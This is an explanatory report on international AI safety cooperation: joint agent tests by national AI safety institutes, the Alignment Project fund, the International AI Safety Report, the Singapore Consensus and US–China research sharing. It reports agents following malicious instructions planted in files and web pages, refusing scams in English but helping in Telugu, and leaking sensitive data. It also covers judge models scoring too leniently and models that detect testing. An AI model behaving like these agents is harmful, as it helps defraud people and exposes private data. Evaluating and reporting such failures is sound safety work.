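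Annotators did not always agree on what was harmful. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In Swahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with malicious instructions in files or web pages, but it passed only 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin, according to the Kenyan and Australian sections of the report. The cause could be the agent, the translation or the annotators' standards, and a single run is not enough to tell which. The report's sections also give different figures for Model A's overall pass rate in English, which is 57.1% in Canada's section, 59.5% in Korea's and 60% in France's.

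### Human and automated scoring

Using models as judges would make these tests much cheaper, because fluent speakers would not have to read thousands of records. But of the two models tried as judges, the better one disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The weaker judge's developer claims support only for English.

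The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges labelled the request harmless. They also passed some agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human annotators counted this behaviour as partial compliance.

Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The Japanese institute compared one judge with human annotators on the English tasks. On openly harmful requests, the judge gave an agent a pass rate of 66%, compared with about 49% from the annotators. On tasks containing malicious instructions to leak data, the judge gave 28% and the annotators 84%. An institute that relied on this judge alone would have overestimated the agent's resistance to openly harmful requests and underestimated its resistance to data-leak attacks.

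### What fluent speakers noticed

Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing. In one, the user asked the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN of an M-Pesa mobile-money account. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. In another, the user asked the agent to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code to dial. Both agents did so in both languages. One judge correctly failed the English run but wrongly passed the Telugu one. A team that relied on machine translation and this judge would have recorded the Telugu response as safe, even though the agent had helped with a scam.

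In tests with harmless users, the agents seemed better at resisting malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators, who were fluent in Farsi, saw many more failed tool calls in the Farsi records and suspected that the agents were less able to follow the malicious instructions. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

The French institute looked for circumstances in which agents would refuse a request in one language and comply in the other, but its analysis was inconclusive. Given similar requests for deceptive emails, an agent might refuse only in English or only in French, depending on the exact wording.

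An English-speaking team would probably have missed the Telugu failures and misread the Farsi results. But most of this work needed people who knew the language, wherever their institute was. Canada handled Telugu and Farsi, Singapore handled Hindi and Australia handled Mandarin. A single well-funded institute or company could have hired such people. Kenya's tasks would have been harder to replace, because they required knowledge of how fraud works with local payment systems. For the Hindi version, Singapore changed Safaricom and M-Pesa to Airtel and Airtel Money so the tasks would seem plausible in India.

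### The cyberattack tests

The work on cyberattacks depended much less on local knowledge. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two downloadable models on two sets of hacking exercises. They first used the same settings and then varied them, for example by removing a tool or changing how random the model's output was. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records. Pooling staff let the network try more settings than one institute might have had time for.

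Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text that the models could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, since the better model solved about two-thirds of the exercises in one set but only about a tenth in the other.

The analysis also exposed faults in the tests. In one exercise, the agents' instructions were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake, which a single careful team could also have found, caused four of ten attempts to fail.

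The joint report's analysis shows that more randomness lowered the performance of Model E but not of Model F, but its closing recommendations mistakenly swap the two models. Such an error could occur in any long document, though it is easier to miss when six institutes divide the analysis.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each institute did in the three exercises. They made one record for each institute in each exercise it joined, which gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the third exercise.

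| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

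In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models, so they held both design authority and infrastructure authority (here, control over computing and model access). These two kinds of authority were more separate at ATLAS.

Adan and colleagues divide design authority into two parts. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority is the power to supply tasks or languages within those rules. Kenya gained content authority between the second and third exercises. In the second, in February 2025, it annotated and analysed Swahili answers, and in the third, in July, it also contributed its own tasks and tools. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, only Kenya has no documented model runs.

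National income alone does not explain this division. Canada is a rich country, but it also did translation, annotation and analysis, and there is no record of it running models.

The study relies on published documents, so it cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada may have preferred to spend its staff's time on languages. Kenya may have lacked computing power, or it may have agreed to specialise. The documents may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, so an institute with no documented role may still have done some work. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the members negotiated their roles.

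The documents disagree about who led the July exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, the United Kingdom and Japan, but Seah and colleagues name only the first two. If Japan was a leader, it would be an exception to the pattern, because it had no documented model runs. Japan did help to lead the February exercise, so the department may have confused the two exercises.

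Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat either test. This matters less for the February exercise, because the network published the prompts and anyone can download the two models, so Kenya would mainly need staff and computing power. Repeating the July exercise would depend on Model A's developer, because the model's parameters are not public.

They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. This would give smaller institutes the experience to work alone, but it would also require more coordination. In the pilot, three institutes had to debug their code together before their scores on a simple maths test agreed. Based on the February exercise, one possible compromise is for one institute to run the full test for consistency while others repeat the part they know best.

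### A test by two institutes

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have also run a joint test without the rest of the network. They tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, such as customer support, when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described the test, and a fuller report by Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) followed in June.

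The test had 12 tasks and covered five kinds of failure: not recognising that data are sensitive, showing them to the wrong person, breaking a stated policy, using more data than the task requires, and going beyond the access the agent should have. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the task but mishandled data along the way, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

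Both institutes used the same scenarios, but each built its own software and ran the agents itself. Each therefore controlled the infrastructure for its own tests, which Kenya and Canada apparently did not in the larger exercise. Separate software also provides a check on errors, as separate detectors did for ATLAS and CMS. If the two institutes' results differ, they have to work out why, as in the pilot. But each has only one partner to consult, whereas the nine members in the July exercise formed 36 pairs.

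The smaller test covered far fewer tasks, and two institutes cannot supply as many languages or as much local knowledge as nine. A two-institute test suits a question that two capable institutes can answer with their own staff, while a larger group makes more sense when the test needs something only other members can provide.

### After July 2025

Adan and colleagues found that the network had published no further joint test by October 2026. Other international testing has continued. In the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found that the applications' security was inconsistent and their protection across languages was inadequate.

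The network completed its first document on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on defining the purpose of a test, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and finding errors. These were the main difficulties in the pilot, so the joint work has at least produced advice that others can use. It is not known whether evaluators will follow it. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

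Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details of tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. The question of what to withhold seldom arose in the network's three exercises, because they relied mostly on public benchmarks.

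## A shared fund and shared assessments of AI safety

Joint tests of AI models need close coordination, but governments and companies can pool resources without running a study together. They can pay into a common fund that supports separate research teams, as the backers of the Alignment Project do. They can also ask experts from many countries to write a joint account of what is known, as in the International AI Safety Report, or of what researchers should study next, as in the Singapore Consensus.

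### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for AI alignment research, in July 2025. This research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The fund started with just over £15 million, and new backers had raised this to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

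The backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders, several philanthropic funds and four technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. At the launch, the UK government said Amazon would supply up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Universities and charities receive grants, while private investors may offer companies money in exchange for a stake. UK AISI also contributes its researchers' time, because each shortlisted applicant works with an adviser called a research sponsor.

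### How the fund chose its projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent an outline, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Research sponsors judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants who passed then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor's help. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

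| Stage | Number of projects | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | More than 800 | 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Full proposal | 101 | Not published |
| Grant | 60 | 8 countries |

Fewer than 8% of the outlines led to a grant, but about 60% of the full proposals did. The short first stage therefore saved some 700 teams from writing a full proposal that would probably have failed. Much of the work of coordinating a fund like this is in selecting projects. The 60 projects could form 1,770 pairs, but no team has to wait for another. Each team deals mainly with the fund, typically through a monthly call with its sponsor, and receives its money monthly after reporting on its progress.

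The number of countries comes from the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The drop from 42 applicant countries to eight with grants is not by itself a sign of bias, because at this success rate a country with five applications of average quality would have only about a one in three chance of winning any grant. We would need the number of applications from each country to tell whether the panel favoured some countries.

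Applicants could work alone, in a small team or in a consortium, and the fund stated no preference. It asked only for clear roles and responsibilities, a weaker requirement than the integration plan Cummings recommends.

### What the projects study

UK AISI describes three of the projects in detail. The non-profit LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of it proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks the source of its information and how trustworthy that source is, which should help it distinguish facts from opinions. LawZero is training the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue goals of its own.

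The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues on the rules and incentives around AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. Developers can build an AI system that forgets something on command, which people cannot do. A system that had forgotten its earlier safety tests might, for example, be less able to recognise the next one. The economists want to know what such choices make possible and what their drawbacks are.

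Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many sets of parameters can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The Stanford project will test it on a larger scale and examine whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards safer models.

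These projects apply computer science, economics and ideas from physics to the same broad problem, but separately. The economists need not understand the optimiser, and no team is responsible for combining the results. The dispute over the Human Brain Project suggested that this is a reasonable way to begin in a field that still disagrees about its methods. It becomes a problem later if several methods work but nobody has the money or mandate to combine them.

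It is too early to judge the fund by its findings. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so some of those announced in February 2026 could continue until early 2028.

The fund's future is less certain. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect the same. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A voluntary coalition like this one can stop after one round, whereas CERN's members must pay every year under a treaty. The uncertainty affects research that takes longer than two years, as well as rejected applicants who had hoped to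 revise their proposals and reapply.

### Company money and independence

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of systems whose risks the fund's researchers study, so they have an interest in which projects receive money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only allows the fund to support more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support part of this claim. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant. Applicants therefore had no reason to tailor their proposals to OpenAI, but Anthropic had backed the fund from the start.

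The fund's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. Any funder may score applications by its own criteria, and these scores can inform the final decision. The main safeguards are checks for conflicts of interest and a rule that keeps research sponsors off the final panel. That rule prevents sponsors from favouring teams they have helped, but it doesn't limit funders.

Another weakness is that the fund has no common rule on publication, like the one that required the human genome centres to post their data within a day. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Some findings about dangerous behaviour may deserve a delay, but outsiders would find it easier to trust a rule that applied to every funder. Researchers keep the intellectual property they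 create, and the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it and to let others use it.

Some of the fund's advisers also have overlapping roles. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. One adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received a grant. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers' stated role does not include choosing individual grants, and LawZero's proposal may well have deserved its money. The fund could remove much of the doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

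Company backers could also have a subtler influence, by shaping which questions get studied. Even a fair panel can only choose among the proposals it receives, and applicants write these to match the fund's published priorities. There is no evidence that a company shaped those priorities. OpenAI says it wants independent work because today's main methods may fail on future systems and the field will then need ideas that companies did not pursue, which is a plausible reason. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund could have supported about 12 fewer of its 60 projects, at the average of roughly £450,000 each.

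### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

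Governments take part by nominating experts to the report's advisory panel. The 2025 Singapore Consensus says that 33 governments backed the first edition, compared with 29 for the second. The 33 probably include three international organisations, in which case the number of countries fell only from 30 to 29.

The nominated experts advise on the text but do not negotiate it. A group of writers led by Bengio drafts the chapters, revises them after comments from the panel and outside reviewers, and has the final say. A government can therefore press for a change through its nominee but cannot veto a sentence. Governments have much more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because they must approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but afterwards a government cannot easily claim that it never accepted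 the conclusions. Governments can more easily ignore the AI report because they did not have to approve it.

The writers can also describe disputes without settling them. The 2026 edition reports that some researchers expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others expect widespread use of AI to reduce both employment and wages considerably. It also treats everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as plausible up to 2030. Such a wide range is not much help to a minister planning for 2030, but a narrower forecast would have implied an agreement that does not exist.

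The 2026 edition draws on more evidence from real use than the first edition but is similarly cautious. It says, for example, that test results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and that most risks lack good data on how often harm occurs. Some of what the first edition said about capabilities soon became outdated, because developers had found ways to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power to work through intermediate steps. The report's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 instead of waiting for the next edition.

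### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence, whereas the Singapore Consensus lists the research its contributors consider most important. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* how they chose the priorities. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone invited to a conference in Singapore received the draft. The committee then revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the conference, and kept the points with broad support.

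In 2026 the organisers used much the same method, starting from the earlier edition.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members, including all 8 from 2025 |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
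| Separate report on AI agents | No | Yes, with ten principles |

The number of countries hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but the kinds of organisation did. In 2025 most of the Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes. In 2026 they also included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. The committee gained two members from research institutes in Shanghai and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

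Societal resilience is only partly a new area, since the 2025 edition already covered it in a subsection on control, next to one on monitoring AI systems across society. Bengio and colleagues made it a main area because misuse and accidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. They also put more emphasis on models that anyone can download, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and on models that can detect when they are being tested.

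The principles in the report on AI agents include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The report also describes how developers say they manage the risks of agents in practice, and compares their methods with official guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This makes it more informative than another list of priorities, although the companies were describing their own practices.

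### Looking for an effect on money and research

The 2026 meeting aimed partly to speed up investment in safety research, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a page by IMDA, the Singapore government agency that helped to organise the meeting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a page by the conference itself, SCAI, says the 2025 edition was meant to encourage international research collaboration.

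There is little evidence that either has happened because of the Consensus. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from the same agency, argues that the 2025 edition gives countries a common language and a shared research roadmap, but it does not name a grant or project that changed as a result. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still only say they hope their work will inform research funding. Singapore has since announced a national AI research plan worth over S$1 billion, according to MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026). The plan is meant to strengthen the country's AI research in general, so we should not count it as money the Consensus attracted.

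The Alignment Project opened three months after the first Singapore meeting and funds some of the same kinds of research, but these similar priorities are weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the project. The committee had used UK AISI's research agenda as one of its sources, so the influence could have run from the institute to the Consensus.

Similar wording is not enough to show that the Consensus influenced a funder. More convincing evidence could come from a funder saying that it changed a call for proposals because of the Consensus, or from researchers comparing spending on the topics it names with spending on similar topics it omits, before and after publication. The comparison would be difficult because the document covers so much of the field. The 2026 edition sets out priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking the areas or proposing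 budgets for them, so a funder could continue most of its existing work and still claim to follow the Consensus.

In some areas, applying existing methods may be more urgent than doing more research. Bengio and colleagues consider the science on child sexual abuse material fairly mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. For these problems, a shared research agenda helps less than a law or contract that makes companies use what already works.

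The meetings gathered expertise, and agreeing on a text gives people from rival companies and countries common terms and may make later cooperation easier. But the Singapore Consensus contains no new experiments, and the International AI Safety Report mainly reviews other people's work. New findings from shared programmes would have to come from the joint tests and, eventually, from the projects that the Alignment Project is funding.

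### The weaknesses of consensus

A text that a hundred people can accept is likely to leave out whatever some of them strongly oppose. This is a greater risk for the Singapore Consensus, which keeps points with broad support, than for the International AI Safety Report, which can describe disputes. A list of priorities may omit a proposal that ten good researchers favour and ninety reject, even though it might be the one that works.

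The contributors did agree on substantive claims. The 2026 Consensus warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years, and it criticises developers for failing to prevent incidents. Company employees contributed to it, which makes it harder for their employers to dismiss these claims as alarmism from outsiders.

The two assessments are also less independent of each other than they seem. Bengio chairs one and helped to lead the other. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, has also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and both editions of the Consensus drew on that report. Agreement between the two assessments therefore adds little confirmation. The agreement between ATLAS and CMS was much stronger evidence, because the two teams had worked separately. However, the overlap between the assessments lets a small group that knows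 both texts use the same definitions and avoid repeating work. Governments that want an independent check should ask different people to review the same evidence.

Even a broad and honest agreement can be wrong. Much of the field was mistaken about how much text models like BLOOM needed, as DeepMind's experiments showed, and a larger meeting of the same experts might have endorsed the mistake. Funders therefore have good reason to reserve some money for research outside the agreed priorities. The Alignment Project's rules allow this to some extent, because UK AISI told applicants it was open to innovative topics beyond its list.

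## What can be shared across borders: secrecy, model access and research between rivals

The national AI safety institutes could run their joint tests partly because their governments are mostly on good terms, and partly because they used public questions and mainly models that anyone can download. Cooperation is harder when the material is secret or the partner is a rival. The United States and China face both obstacles. Their companies build most of the leading models, and their governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power.

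American and Chinese scientists cooperate far more than their governments do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from the two countries work together more than those from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

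### What rivals could study together

Rivals have shared knowledge about dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

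Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety research would be similarly safe to share. They consider four risks:

- Joint research may make AI systems more capable everywhere. Some methods for making a model follow instructions safely also make it more useful.
- It may help the rival to catch up or pull ahead.
- It may expose secrets about other technology. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
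- It may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters.

| Area | Example | Why it might be safe to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It checks a claim and need not reveal anything else | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
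| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know | Governments could steer the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Each side could see some of what the other does with it | A partner could use it to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | It measures a model without improving it | Methods for getting the best performance from a model could help a rival |

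Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against it on the last two.

Verification is narrower than evaluation. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model learned from, whereas a verifier checks the claim that the model learned from a particular dataset. Governments can therefore limit in advance what the other side will discover. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets members fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

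Sharing a protocol can reveal even less. Two governments could agree that an AI agent entering a computer system without permission counts as an incident, and that a report of one must give the time, the system affected and the damage. Neither would have to show the other a model or describe its own defences.

Tests for knowledge of chemical or biological weapons are different because the tests themselves can reveal dangerous information. To write good questions about making a pathogen, a specialist has to identify the difficult steps and the mistakes that beginners make, so the questions are a partial guide to making one. The results show which models give useful help and with which steps, and other people could reuse the prompts that drew out the best answers. The choice of questions could also reveal what a government's defence scientists know. Publishing the whole test would let others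 check it, but could also help someone build a weapon.

### Objections to the ranking

The four areas are so broad that risk often varies more within them than between them. A test for biased text, for example, is an evaluation that exposes no military secrets, while many governments would refuse verification that let foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of both kinds. Governments would therefore do better to assess each proposed project against the four risks than to approve or reject a whole area.

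The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation to future research, so its ranking considers only the dangers. Protocols rank well largely because they contain little that is new. A common definition of an incident would be useful, but it would not help anyone detect whether a model is deceiving its testers. A riskier project that could help with that might be the better choice.

Another drawback of verification is that a failure could be very harmful. A backdoor in a shared set of test questions might produce some false scores, but one in a tool for checking compliance with a treaty could let a country break the treaty unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. This should work better for software than for chips, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect.

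None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a government that is behind in AI might rank the areas differently, because the chance to catch up, which the leading country sees as a danger, is a reason for it to take part. For example, China might find a shared computing cluster attractive because it would help China catch up, and the United States would hesitate to provide one for that reason.

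Governments have run several joint evaluations and hardly any joint verification. This also appears to contradict the ranking, but China does not belong to the network that ran those evaluations. The network's experience suggests what friendly governments find practical and is a poor guide to what rivals would accept.

### What broken ties have cost

Political ruptures help researchers estimate what governments lose when they restrict scientific cooperation. A war or an official investigation can cut scientists off from foreign colleagues regardless of how productive the scientists are, so these cases suffer less from selection effects.

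The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of international associations and conferences for several years. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that after 1914 scientists cited recent foreign research less often. The titles of papers from different countries also became less alike, a sign that scientists were sharing fewer ideas across borders.

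To measure the effect on output, they compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad before the war with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but only those who had relied on foreign work lost their main source of new ideas. Their output of papers in top journals fell relative to the other group's, and they produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%.

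The comparison removes effects that the war had on all scientists, but not every difference between fields. If governments moved more chemists than mathematicians into weapons work, and chemists had also relied more on foreign research, some of the decline would be due to the weapons work. The estimate also comes from a time when new results arrived in printed journals. Today a Chinese researcher can read an American paper online within hours, so a rupture would damage joint projects, visits and the sharing of unpublished knowledge more than access to published papers.

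Recent evidence from the United States and China points to smaller losses. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average number of publications did not measurably fall. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2–6% less productive than would otherwise be expected, which the paper attributes to growing hostility towards these scientists.

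Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the investigations into foreign influence that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. They used the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, particularly when the count gave more weight to influential papers.

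This is a better comparison than one with scientists who had no foreign partners, because people who work internationally tend to be more productive. The pandemic may still have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Some of the loss could also come from how papers are counted, since a scientist who stops writing joint papers loses credit for them even if their solo work continues.

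Both studies cover the early years of the tensions, and neither is about AI safety. They also count only papers, so they cannot show whether the restrictions kept any dangerous or valuable knowledge from a rival. A government could accept a loss of a few per cent for that protection, but it should not assume that cutting ties does no harm to research.

### Six obstacles to sharing

Governments classify some of their own findings. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 created a secret process in which the National Security Agency measures how well frontier models carry out cyberattacks, and officials share the findings only where they consider it appropriate. The report also says that the American AI institute has tested some models in classified settings. Even a friendly foreign institute may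 not know whether the US government is already aware of a danger it has found. In Canada, the research council and the signals-intelligence agency jointly fund AI security research that is unclassified from the start, so that researchers can publish it.

Export controls restrict goods, software and technical knowledge that could help another country's armed forces or industry. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export even if the colleague works in the United States. Published research is generally exempt, so researchers may be allowed to publish a joint paper but not to share the unpublished designs behind it.

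The controls increasingly cover computing power too. In November 2026 the US government issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that some Chinese organisations had been renting processors in overseas data centres instead of buying restricted hardware. A shared cluster for safety research might need an exemption before its Chinese members could log in from China.

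Companies also have secrets, including their training data, methods and unreleased models. They may be happy to tell a safety researcher how a model learned to refuse dangerous requests, but the same information would interest a competitor and might help people evade the safeguards. Joint tests sometimes leave out names for this reason. In the institutes' test of July 2025, readers know the commercial agent only as Model A, so they cannot use its results to choose or avoid a product.

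A model's weights (its parameters) need stronger protection than most company data. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But some safety research depends on access to the weights, or to the calculations that the model makes with them. A researcher who can look inside the model, rather than only send it questions and read the answers, may be able to tell whether it recognised that it was being tested. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on standards for protecting weights without describing their own defences, as countries have done for cryptographic equipment.

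Records of real conversations would be some of the best evidence of how people misuse chatbots or are harmed by them, but they contain names, medical details and other private information. Both the European Union and China restrict the transfer of personal data abroad. Removing names may not be enough, because a person's job, town and illness can together identify them. Researchers can share totals instead, but then others cannot check how they classified each conversation.

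Researchers may need permission to publish a finished study. Under prepublication review, a government, funder or company reads a paper before release and may ask for changes. This can catch dangerous details or factual errors. However, a company that can block papers could allow only the favourable ones to appear, which would mislead readers even if every published paper were accurate. A right to comment within a fixed period, such as 30 days, offers much of the same protection without the power to block publication.

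### Access that developers can withdraw

Researchers described the effects of some of these obstacles in a consultation by the Paris Peace Forum, which promotes international cooperation, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The two organisations asked researchers and funders in ten countries about work that combines AI safety and cybersecurity.

According to the resulting white paper, access to the most capable models has improved mainly for national institutes and a small group of approved evaluators. Other researchers depend on the companies whose products they want to assess, because those companies can grant or withdraw access as they choose. Even without any threat from a company, a researcher who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be careful about what to publish. Some governments have begun to make access compulsory, but mostly for regulators and the evaluators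 they appoint.

The results of cyberattack tests are also hard to reproduce, because teams use their own questions, have different access to the models and can afford different amounts of computing power. A model's measured ability keeps rising as the evaluator spends more on computing, so a team with little money may report that a model cannot break into a system when a richer team would find that it can. The institutes had a similar problem with a maths test in their first joint exercise, but they could compare their code and trace the cause, which independent teams under different contracts often can't do.

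An independent researcher in Switzerland told the organisers that the field broadly knows what to study but lacks a "shared, governed substrate" for studies that others can reproduce and compare. The researcher presumably meant common computing, data and rules of access. A common laboratory could provide these, but even a contract that gave several teams the same access to the same version of a model would help.

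The consultation is useful as testimony but cannot show how common these problems are. The Paris Peace Forum does not report how many people took part, and the white paper mostly summarises their answers, with a few anonymous quotations. The white paper's publishers are also looking for partners in a programme meant to solve the problems it describes. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, also co-wrote the paper on cooperation between rivals, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

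The European Commission takes a similar view of access. In its July 2026 plan on cybersecurity and AI, which the white paper summarises, it observes that most external testing of advanced models takes place outside the EU and that European organisations can see little of how each company decides who gets access. The Commission plans a common European approach, including measures for when a developer restricts or withdraws a model. It had not yet decided whether the plan's funding and testing facilities would support independent researchers or mainly serve regulators.

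### Working without full disclosure

One compromise between publishing everything and sharing nothing is to share a test's method but keep its questions private. An institute can publish its rules for writing and scoring questions, along with a few harmless examples. Keeping the other questions secret stops developers from training a model on the answers and avoids giving the public a list of dangerous problems.

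Outsiders cannot judge the quality of test questions that are kept private. In the institutes' cyberattack tests, analysts could trace some failures to a misnamed file because they could read the task and the records. When questions are private, only the institute that wrote them can find such errors.

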